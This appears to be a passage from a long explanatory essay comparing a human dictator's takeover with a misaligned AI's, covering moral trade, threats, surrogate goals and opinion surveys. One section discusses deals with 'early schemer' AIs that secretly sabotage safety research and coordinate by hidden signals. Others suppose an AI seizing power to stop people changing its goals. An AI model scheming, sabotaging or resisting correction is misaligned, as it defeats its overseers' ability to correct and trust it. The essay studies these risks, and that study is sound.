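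Even honest advice might not persuade anyone. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought might have no effect on them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. They also ask us to imagine choosing a birthday present for our partner while suspecting that, after years of reflection, we would no longer think our partner's interests deserved special treatment. Most of us would buy the present anyway.

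Wealth might make a ruler more generous, because selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than the wish to help others. Once a ruler has every possible comfort, even a faint concern for other people might decide what happens to the remaining galaxies. But some selfish wants have no limit. A ruler might keep wanting more shrines to themselves, more blissful copies of their own mind, or more galaxies to own. Today's billionaires are a discouraging precedent. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

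### What if there is a moral truth?

*Moral realism* is the view that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider convergence more likely if realism is true, because a ruler who reasoned well could discover those facts. But they expect the truth to be very strange. Ethics might turn out to be far from common sense, as physics did, and the ruler might then learn the truth and not care about it.

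Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at all reluctant to do it. Externalists think this is possible. If they are right, a dictator could accept every correct moral claim and carry on as before, much as many people accept that they should give more to charity and then don't. Internalists think moral beliefs necessarily motivate us to some extent. If they are right, a dictator who liked being in charge would have a reason to avoid learning anything that might make them want to stop.

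If moral realism is false, rulers would find it easier to follow the "right" morality, because it would be closer to what they already wanted, but they would be much less likely to agree with anyone else. On the simplest anti-realist view, a form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. A ruler would then have to come to share your preferences for the two of you to converge, which is very unlikely. A more sophisticated version uses the preferences you would have after ideal reflection. But each person would have to choose how to reflect, for example how much to trust their first intuitions or how far they were willing to change, and different choices could lead to very different preferences.

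Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences to create, as Carlsmith's example of two definitions of pleasure showed. They could get little guidance from human nature, because humans have never had many of the possible experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreeing on the best experience to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

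Realism and convergence are nevertheless separate questions. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that an anti-realist could expect all humans to agree after enough reflection, and a realist could expect them never to agree even though one of them was right. Convergence is the question that matters for predicting what a dictator would do, and we could learn something about it from evidence about how people change their minds.

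So far, that evidence comes from familiar situations. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online discussion about whether there is a natural concept of goodness, claims that neither humans nor language models have found one, and that our morals fail badly outside everyday experience. The participant's list of unsolved problems includes what someone with power over everyone else should do.

### Why MacAskill puts the future at 5 to 10 percent

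In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill said that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1 percent of what it could be. After hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent. When he studied them more closely, he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent.

He and Moorhouse still think that most people are unlikely to converge. Their main hope is that a minority might find good values and get much of what they want by trading with people who have different priorities. Under a dictatorship, that minority might have nothing to trade, which would remove most of the reason for raising the estimate. The figure is also an average over every future in which humanity avoids extinction and doesn't lose control to AI, including futures with dictators. A typical dictatorship is therefore probably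 worth less than 5 percent, unless the ruler is unusually good.

MacAskill's estimate is much lower than the 0.4 used here for a future without a takeover. If he is right, a takeover would destroy much less value. Suppose an ordinary human future is worth 0.08, a dictator's future 0.02 and an AI's future 0. Either takeover would then lose less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and the difference between the two would be only 0.02. If 2 percent of dictators made the future worth −1 instead, the average for dictators would fall to about zero, the same as for an AI. The comparison therefore depends more on the risk of terrible futures when we are more pessimistic about ordinary ones.

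### Does a human ruler start closer to the rest of us?

Shah trusts future generations more than an AI because he shares much more with them, and that reason also applies to a human ruler. A ruler who started out similar to other people and thought carefully might end up with values that many of us would also reach.

In the random-walk model, this advantage could fade. Suppose a human ruler's views start 1 unit from yours and an AI's start 10 units away, and reflection then moves your views and the ruler's a typical distance *R* each, in random directions. If the initial gap is *d*, the typical gap afterwards is √(d² + 2R²). After a little reflection (*R* = 1), the human is 1.7 units from you and the AI is 10.1. After a great deal (*R* = 100), both are about 141 units away, and the human's advantage has almost vanished.

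If instead there is a moral truth that every reflective mind would come to accept, both rulers end up with the same values and the head start doesn't matter either. It matters after long reflection only if humans converge with one another but not with AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this less plausible than the alternatives. They think that shared human preferences are too weak to make people converge on such specific values, and that anything in the world strong enough to do so would probably lead AIs and aliens to the same values.

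This is a good argument about rulers who reflect for a very long time, but many wouldn't. A ruler who acted on their existing values would keep whatever advantage those values had at the start, and that could be most of what matters to someone who wants a future with friendship and music in it.

An AI might start with values close to ours too if, as Barnett expects, it learns human moral concepts from its training text. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the world has natural divisions that both humans and AIs learn as concepts, so he doesn't expect AIs to care about anything wholly alien. Their values might change as they learned more, but human values have also changed. A thousand years ago, many people would have said that only God was good.

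Even if Davidson is right about concepts, he may be too optimistic about goals, since an AI can understand friendship without wanting any to exist. Training also rewards sensible answers to familiar moral questions, but nobody has trained an AI on what it should conclude after a thousand years of thinking about a galaxy. People haven't had that training either, but they have at least changed their minds over a lifetime, and others have seen the results.

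Whether a human or an AI ruler is more likely to reach a great future might depend a lot on how willing each is to reflect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that only humans would converge, a 40 percent chance that both humans and AIs would, and a 50 percent chance that neither would. Let *h* be the chance that a human ruler reflects sincerely and acts on the result, and *a* the chance that an AI ruler does. If a ruler reaches a great future only by reflecting in a world where their kind converges, the chances are 0.5*h* for the human and 0.4*a* for the AI. The AI has the better chance if *a* is more than 1.25 times *h*.

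Human usurpers are probably bad at reflection, because they tend to be sure of themselves and surrounded by flatterers. A patient AI that cared about getting ethics right could easily be more than 1.25 times as likely as a human usurper to change its aims for good reasons. But an AI that seized power may well have done so to stop people from changing its goals, and it would then have the same reason to avoid arguments that might change them. People are much worse than such an AI at protecting their values. They grow old, fall in love, get bored and lose their faith without planning to, so a human ruler who had decided never to change might change anyway, though not necessarily for the better.

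## Could bargaining between moral views rescue either outcome?

A ruler who never adopts good values might still allow a good future if people with better values could make a deal with the ruler. MacAskill hopes for this kind of trade, which requires each side to have something the other wants.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives an everyday example. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and finds it slightly more convenient to eat meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian as long as she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

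A *moral trade* is an exchange like this, between parties with different moral views who each judge that it makes the world better. (Ord's definition is slightly broader, and would include Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat.) Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wasn't about to give it up anyway. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is harder to achieve, because a contract can't establish what someone would otherwise have done. Either friend can also refuse the deal, so it has to be better for both of them than no deal.

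### Sharing out the galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought apply this idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people in the future have fairly ordinary hopes, which they could fulfil within the Milky Way, and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could shape the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would then get close to the best future it can imagine.

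The minority gains the most. If it had 1 percent of the power and everyone took galaxies in proportion to their power, it would get 1 percent of the galaxies. Under the deal, it gets nearly all of them, almost a hundred times as many, and the majority loses very little.

This works only because one group wants nearby galaxies and the other doesn't mind where its galaxies are. Groups might also differ in how soon they want resources, how much risk they accept, or whether they want habitable planets or beautiful scenery. Sometimes they can share resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both.

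Both groups must also be able to enforce the deal, or the majority could take the other galaxies back later. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to help by making contracts that nobody can break and by finding and negotiating deals with almost no effort or expense. Finally, the minority needs some power of its own, because otherwise the majority has no reason to negotiate with it.

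### When everyone wants everything

Deals are much less valuable if both groups want as many galaxies as possible and value each extra one as much as the last. Suppose two such groups have one galaxy each. The best they can do is find a kind of society that both consider nearly ideal and build it in both galaxies. Each group then has two good galaxies instead of one, so trade at most doubles what it gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal according to a hundred different views, which probably doesn't exist.

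People with similar values can be especially bad trading partners. Two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Such unlimited wants are unusual today, but great wealth might make them common, since people would already have satisfied their other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as among people in general. If 1 percent of people were altruists, they would make up about 10 percent of those competing for the distant galaxies. Without large gains from trade, they might get about a tenth of those galaxies instead of nearly all.

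Trade can still achieve a lot if people who want everything also share some weaker wish. In an example from Forethought, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person most wants to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. Everyone also values galaxies full of flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much. Without a deal, each person chooses the simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person values all million galaxies at a thousandth of a unit each, for a total of 1,000 units.

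In general, if *N* people with equal resources value the shared good *m* times as much as their private one, they all gain from switching to the shared good when *N* × *m* is greater than 1. For a dictator, *N* is 1, and since *m* is less than 1, the dictator spends everything on simulations of themselves. So a typical person who would vote for the civilisations as one citizen among a million would create none of them as sole ruler. Concentrated power can therefore ruin the future even if the ruler's values are no worse than anyone else's.

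The agreement is hard to maintain, because each person would do even better by keeping their own simulations while everyone else created civilisations. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. But some people might spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods however much good it did, so an agreement wouldn't lead them to spend more. And even if everyone wanted the same thing, it could be worthless or cruel.

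### How many rulers would it take?

Suppose 1 percent of people hold some valuable moral view, and chance decides who rules. The probability that a group of *n* rulers includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. To see how much this could matter, suppose also that one such person could use trade to make the future worth 0.3, and that it would otherwise be worth 0.02:

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one holds the view | Expected value of the future |
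| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | About 10% | 0.05 |
| 100 | About 63% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.30 |

The view's average share of power is 1 percent in every row. If the value of the future were proportional to that share, the number of rulers wouldn't matter. It matters because trade makes the first ruler with the view far more valuable than the second or the hundredth. With one ruler, there is only a 1 percent chance that someone with the view holds all the power, but with a thousand, there is almost certainly somebody who can bargain for it.

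Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a more detailed estimate, guessing that between one in four and one in a million people would end up with the right values and devote most of their resources to them. Other people would want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible. If the two groups are equally common and most people care little about distant galaxies, those with the right values can expect about half of the possible value once there are enough rulers to include both groups. On these guesses, adding rulers keeps helping until there are somewhere between 10,000 and a million, far more than almost any coup would involve.

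A real ruling group would also be much less varied than a random one. People plotting a coup have to trust one another with a dangerous secret, so they are likely to come from the same company or the same president's staff. If a hundred plotters came from five circles of friends and everyone in a circle thought alike, the group would be only as varied as five random people. The chance that it included the valuable view would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent. Certain kinds of people are also more likely to join a coup. If only one plotter in a thousand held the view, even a hundred independently chosen plotters would have less than a 10 percent chance of including someone who held it.

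Having one good member in the group doesn't guarantee a good deal either. That person's bargaining power depends on what happens if the talks fail. Someone who controls part of the robot army can demand a lot, but a junior member the others could easily expel can only ask for favours. The rest of the group might also ban what the minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could consider some of the best things money can buy.

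The ruler's subjects would be in an even worse position. They might offer loyalty or sincere admiration, which force can't easily produce, but a ruler who can design subjects could get those without bargaining.

A lone ruler could still make a kind of bargain among their own values. Ord describes someone who wants to fly to Paris but worries about the climate, so they fly and pay to offset twice the emissions. A dictator could satisfy a faint concern for strangers in the same way, with galaxies the dictator didn't need. But nobody could bargain on behalf of values the dictator didn't have.

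More speculatively, the dictator might cooperate with distant civilisations they can never contact. If the universe is big enough, it may contain huge numbers of rulers who reason similarly. A dictator who chooses to create something they would all value then has evidence that many of the others are doing the same. Forethought thinks this could give even a dictator a strong reason to create shared goods, though its authors disagree about how strong. As with Christiano's argument for being generous to other civilisations, this only helps if the ruler finds the reasoning convincing, and someone who has just staged a coup may not find it so.

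People could also make deals before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. For example, two governments with equal chances of winning a race to build advanced AI might agree that the winner will leave a fifth of all galaxies to the loser. Once one has won, it has no reason to make this deal. A usurper who had broken the constitution would probably break this promise too, so the agreement would need AI systems that enforced it even against their own ruler.

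### Could people make a deal with a misaligned AI?

People would have very little to offer an AI that had already taken over. It could do their work better and take whatever they owned. People might still have a few weapons, as in Bales's divided galaxy, or the AI might hope that aliens would reward it for sparing them.

If several AIs with different goals took over together, they could trade with one another, and one that cared about people might secure something for them. The number of different value systems would matter more than the number of AIs, because a million copies of a model with the same goals would be no better for moral trade than a single dictator.

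Bargaining has better prospects before any takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have even a 1 percent chance of gaining much control over the future. A more powerful AI would probably ignore any offer and try to take everything. An early schemer knows that a better model, with possibly quite different goals, will soon replace it. It can't make a deal with a successor that doesn't exist yet, so humans may be its best trading partners.

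The AI could admit that it is misaligned and demonstrate how, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal security flaws or the secret signals that AIs use to coordinate. In return, people would donate money to a foundation that represented its interests. The AI might spend the money on computing power to think about its values, or on a cause it cared about. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people had good enough tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

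Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 70 percent chance of keeping control, a later AI has a 29 percent chance of taking over and the early AI has a 1 percent chance. The early AI's help would raise people's chance to 85 percent, and people offer it 2 percent of the future in return. If the AI helps, it can expect 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 percent of the future, instead of 1 percent. People can expect 0.85 × 98, or about 83 percent, instead of 70. But if the AI thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their promise, its expected share falls to 0.85 percent and it should refuse. People would then have to offer more than about 2.4 percent to persuade it to help.

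An AI has good reasons to doubt such promises. It can't sue anyone, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people have so much control over AIs that AIs struggle to judge whether what they're told is true. A company could stage a negotiation just to get a confession. The foundation would help, because the AI would be relying on trustees chosen for the job instead of the company. A record of keeping promises, especially quickly, would also help.

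Promises of small payments are easier to believe than promises of large ones. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests trying to make AIs risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest, safe payment to a risky attempt to take over the world. Modest payments would also do little to help it take over. But this approach requires developers to shape the AI's attitude to risk even though they failed to shape its other goals.

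The AI's promises are hard to believe as well. If it says it has stopped sabotaging research, it may be years before anyone can check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying for evidence of misalignment that researchers can verify immediately. This seems sensible, since such deals require much less trust than promises about the distant future.

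A company also has no authority to promise an AI part of humanity's future. One commenter on the *Taxonomy* expected governments to take "an extremely grim view" of private negotiations with AIs known to be misaligned. There might be little time to negotiate, because if AI improves quickly, models could go from easy to control to too powerful to be won over by a deal within one model generation. And some AIs would want things that nobody should give them, such as power over digital minds they meant to torture.

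These deals would be useful even if they only revealed that an AI was misaligned, because its developers could then be more careful with the next one. They might also affect the chance of a human takeover. An AI that expected an elected government to pay it would have a reason to oppose a coup, since the coup's leaders might not keep the government's promise. But those leaders could try to outbid the government.

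### How threats could ruin everything

Bargaining can also make the world worse. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. He isn't very worried about this, because vegetarians would stop offering to pay if doing so did more harm than good.

A *threat* is more dangerous. It is a commitment to make the world worse by another party's values unless that party gives something up. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice in it, which isn't true of either friend in a moral trade.

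Bob could commit to never giving in. If Alice believed him, she would gain nothing by threatening him. But she might think he was bluffing, or she might have made her own commitment before she learned about his, and then she would carry out the threat. Baumann also warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that extorters might punish people who adopt such a policy, to deter others.

Better ways of making commitments could therefore increase the danger, even though moral trade depends on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. They would then be unable to back out of a conflict that neither wanted.

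Even a few threats, if carried out, could do more harm than trade does good. Suppose that a single ruler's future is worth 0.02 and that bargaining between many groups would raise this to 0.4, before counting any threats. Suppose also that a share *t* of all resources would go to carrying out threats to create agony. If agony counts *w* times as much as joy, the bargaining future is worth about 0.4 − *wt*. When *w* is 1, threats would have to use up 38 percent of all resources to make the bargaining future as bad as the single ruler's. When *w* is 100, as it might be for someone with suffering-focused values, 0.38 percent would be enough.

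Threats do damage even when nobody carries them out. People with good values are probably less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people.

One response is to make threats harmless. Baumann proposes giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, a meaningless goal that it cares about as much as its real ones. His example is preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter would then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing people, and if the talks failed, the only result would be a harmless sphere. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in 2016.

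This would prevent the worst outcomes but not the extortion, because the victim would still give up resources to stop someone from making the sphere. For it to work, the extorter would have to believe that the AI cared about the sphere, and threats to make it would have to work about as well as threats against people. If they worked less well, the extorter would go back to threatening people, and if they worked better, extortion would become more profitable. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. The AI would also need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which is hard.

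Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash, they will have a less destructive conflict than they otherwise would. They don't need to agree on what would be fair, and neither has to lower its demands. But if conflict becomes less destructive, they may be tempted to demand more, so each will want some assurance that the other hasn't.

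CLR expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that people or AIs could accidentally rule them out. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which is normally a sensible rule. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Would a single ruler put an end to threats?

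A ruler with complete control has nobody left to bargain with, and so nobody to threaten or be threatened by. Someone who cares mostly about preventing agony might see this as an advantage of both kinds of takeover.

But a cruel ruler can cause agony without threatening anyone. In the calculation with *w* at 100, suppose the ruler has a 5 percent chance of using a tenth of all resources for cruelty. The expected value of the ruler's future falls from 0.02 to −0.48. Threats would then have to use up about 0.9 percent of all resources, instead of 0.38 percent, before the ruler became the better option. A misaligned AI without spite would do better than a human ruler here, unless it was one of Tomasik's near misses or built workers that suffered.

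A government that answers to many people could also stop threats, by outlawing extortion while still allowing trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with very different values would all accept such a law or that it would last. But if AI can enforce contracts reliably, it might also be able to enforce a ban on threats. This would preserve far more of the future's potential than handing everything to one ruler.

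Having a very large number of independent rulers could bring its own risks. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely, but possible, that one ruler alone could destroy most of the value of the future, perhaps after a failed attempt at extortion. If between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do this, adding more rulers stops helping once there are about 10,000, which is still far more than any plausible group of plotters.

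An incomplete takeover might be worse than either a complete one or none at all. Suppose five dictators or AIs with different values divide the world between them. If each has a 1 percent chance of holding the valuable view, the chance that any of them can bargain for it is only about 5 percent. But threats require only two of them, and each would control billions of people whom another might care about.

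## What do the public and researchers say they prefer?

No published survey appears to have asked people to choose between a dictator with obedient AI and an AI that has taken power for itself. Pollsters have instead asked how much people fear various dangers from AI, who should control it and whether it should govern. The answers are only indirect evidence of how people would rank the two takeovers, and most come from the United States.

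### Do people fear rulers more than machines?

A study for the website Clearer Thinking comes closest to a direct comparison. Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, describes how researchers showed 403 American adults 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. Participants rated each one from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Five of the concerns bear on takeovers:

| Concern | Rank out of 16 |
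| --- | --- |
| AI used for authoritarian control | 3 |
| Concentration of power caused by AI | 5 |
| Ceding more and more control to AIs | 7 |
| Superintelligence | 13 |
| AI suffering | 16 |

Authoritarian control was clearly ahead of superintelligence. Concentration of power may not have been clearly ahead, because most of the concerns had similar average scores.

Even the clear result doesn't show that people think a human takeover would be worse. Someone's concern about a danger depends on both how likely and how bad they think it is. If a person thinks lasting tyranny has a 30 percent chance and AI takeover a 5 percent chance, they might worry more about tyranny even if they think AI takeover would be four times as bad (0.3 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 4). Participants also read that facial recognition had already led to an arrest in a Chinese stadium, whereas superintelligence was "hypothetical".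 In the description of superintelligence, they read that one person who controlled it might control the entire world, so that item covered both kinds of takeover.

Larger surveys show a similar pattern. Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Asked about 20 possible harms, respondents most often worried about job loss (64 percent), and more of them worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

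In an earlier YouGov poll, from March 2025, 74 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, and 37 percent were concerned that it could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites both figures. But the two questions cover a mild version of one danger and an extreme version of the other. You can think technology companies are too powerful without expecting one of them to stage a coup, and an AI could take over without killing everyone.

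The two fears were closer together in the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, run in autumn 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The most widely supported reasons against developing advanced AI were human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which compares the views of the American public with those of AI influencers, lists AI destroying humanity sixth and AI centralising power in a few hands ninth, though a gap of three places in a list of nearly 40 items means little.

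Americans therefore seem somewhat more worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. This probably reflects how believable they find each outcome more than how bad they think it would be.

### Whose control do people want?

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

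These voters clearly don't want AI to take over, but the off-switch question didn't specify who would hold the switch. If only the president could turn off the AI systems that ran the army, the switch would protect people from a misaligned AI but also help the president stay in charge of a loyal one. So support for human control doesn't show how people feel about control by one person.

It is also easy to agree with a survey statement that sounds sensible. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when. In the AI Policy Institute's own survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

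Questions that make people choose are more informative. Asked who should lead on safety standards, 62 percent of the same voters chose the government and 24 percent chose companies. But in Anthropic's survey, only 20 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 15 percent trusted AI companies. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43 percent.

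Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, come closer to asking who should hold power. In spring 2025 they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

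"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and his colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, but some who chose it may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust. Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, even though 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

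People who have a preference tend to want several parties to share control. Either a human takeover or an AI takeover would concentrate control instead. These surveys show people's first choices, but not which takeover they dislike more.

### Would people let AI govern?

A surprisingly large minority of young Americans say they would give AI a great deal of power. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the results of a survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40, which the polling company ran with the website StoppingSocialism.com at the start of November 2025:

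| Proposal, if AI continues to improve | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions, in place of most human lawmakers | 41% | 49% |
| Let it determine people's rights, including speech and religion | 36% | 56% |
| Let it control all of the world's largest militaries | 35% | 56% |

The wording probably raised support. The policy question began with a statement that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, and the military question described an AI with "the express purpose" of reducing deaths in war. Respondents were presumably imagining an AI that would do what its supporters promised, not one that had deceived its developers and seized power.

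The questions also left out whether people could take the power back. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted a guaranteed off switch. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 15 percent would have wanted both AI control of policy and an off switch, because 41 and 74 add up to 115. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that some supporters of AI government want to be able to cancel it, which a takeover would not allow.

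In January 2019, researchers at Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter preferred to have AI rather than politicians make policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). No AI could have done this in 2019, so the answers may reflect what people thought of politicians more than what they thought of AI.

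People are more cautious about specific uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) surveyed people about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Of 3,594 answers, 49 percent favoured less AI in government, 19 percent favoured more, and the rest favoured about the current level. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes another American survey, in which people were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone.

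*Artificial Intelligence in Government* also reports a result relevant to Kolodny's distinction between subordination to a person and subjection to "alien power". Participants rated their agreement that "anonymous forces beyond my control" already make the decisions that affect their lives, and the average was 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who feel this way may see rule by AI as less of a change than philosophers expect.

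Anyone who would rather have an AI than elected lawmakers would presumably prefer the same AI to a dictator. So for a substantial minority, it may not matter much whether the ruler is human. That weakens the claim that people generally value human rule for its own sake, but it is little evidence of how they would feel about an AI with its own goals.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

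A misaligned AI is more likely than a dictator to kill everyone, so which one people consider worse depends partly on how bad they think extinction is. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied views of extinction among 2,507 people in Britain and the United States.

Researchers adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everyone dying. People who choose the second think extinction is uniquely bad because it also destroys the future.

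Different groups read different versions of the story. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
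| It kills people, and humanity has a wonderful future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

When given no prompt, most people focused on the victims. If they thought about takeovers in the same way, they would mostly count deaths, and a human takeover would seem less bad than an AI takeover. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of everyone alive, and a dictator would probably kill far fewer.

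The wonderful future in the last version made survival seem much more important. A future under a permanent tyrant should therefore make survival seem less important, and might lead some people to prefer extinction. The researchers didn't test this, so their results don't show how people would compare an AI that killed everyone with a ruler who kept everyone alive in misery.

Researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. The typical participant was therefore not a strong total utilitarian, and might not see much value in an AI filling the galaxy with happy minds. But the question did not cover how many happy lives would make up for a life of agony, and that number made a large difference to the comparison of cruel rulers with misaligned AI.

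Unlike the public, people who work on existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad when asked Parfit's question. They agree less about how bad it would be for humanity to lose control but survive. In a small online poll, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) chose the mildest scenario they would still call "doom". The options ranged from catastrophic suffering, through extinction and bloodless AI rule, to a world in which humans stay in charge and everyone gains but inequality grows.

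In one poll, about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered did not count losing power to AI as doom. Among the dozen or so who gave probabilities, the median was 15 percent for mass loss of life and 15 percent for losing power without mass loss of life, so counting both as doom would roughly double its probability. One critic of the poll replied that the milder scenarios wouldn't last, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead.

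The poll had only 21 respondents, all volunteers, so its results can't be generalized to other people. It also left out human dictators, though people who don't consider gentle rule by AI to be doom would presumably feel the same about a gentle human dictator.

### What do researchers expect?

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about, if one happened. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered five scenarios. Three involved AI systems with the wrong goals, one was a war that AI had made worse, and one was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

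The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent. The median researcher gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50 percent, about four times as much as misuse. But individuals disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70 percent or more. The median researcher rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

A researcher might give a low estimate for misuse because they think people will rarely use AI to seize power, or because they think people might do so quite often but seldom ruin the whole future. Only the second reason is about how bad human takeover would be. Misuse also included attacks by people who wanted to destroy the world rather than rule it.

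AI researchers in general worry about both dangers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. More than half thought the possibility of AI strengthening authoritarian control deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The first figure measures concern and the second probability, so comparing them can't show which danger researchers think is greater.

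Some of the disagreement is about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could simply turn off an AI that misbehaved. Those in the second saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The first view gives little reason to fear AI takeover, so anyone who holds it and still fears a takeover should fear a human one. But experts in that cluster also tended to think that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may be more reliable than the percentages.

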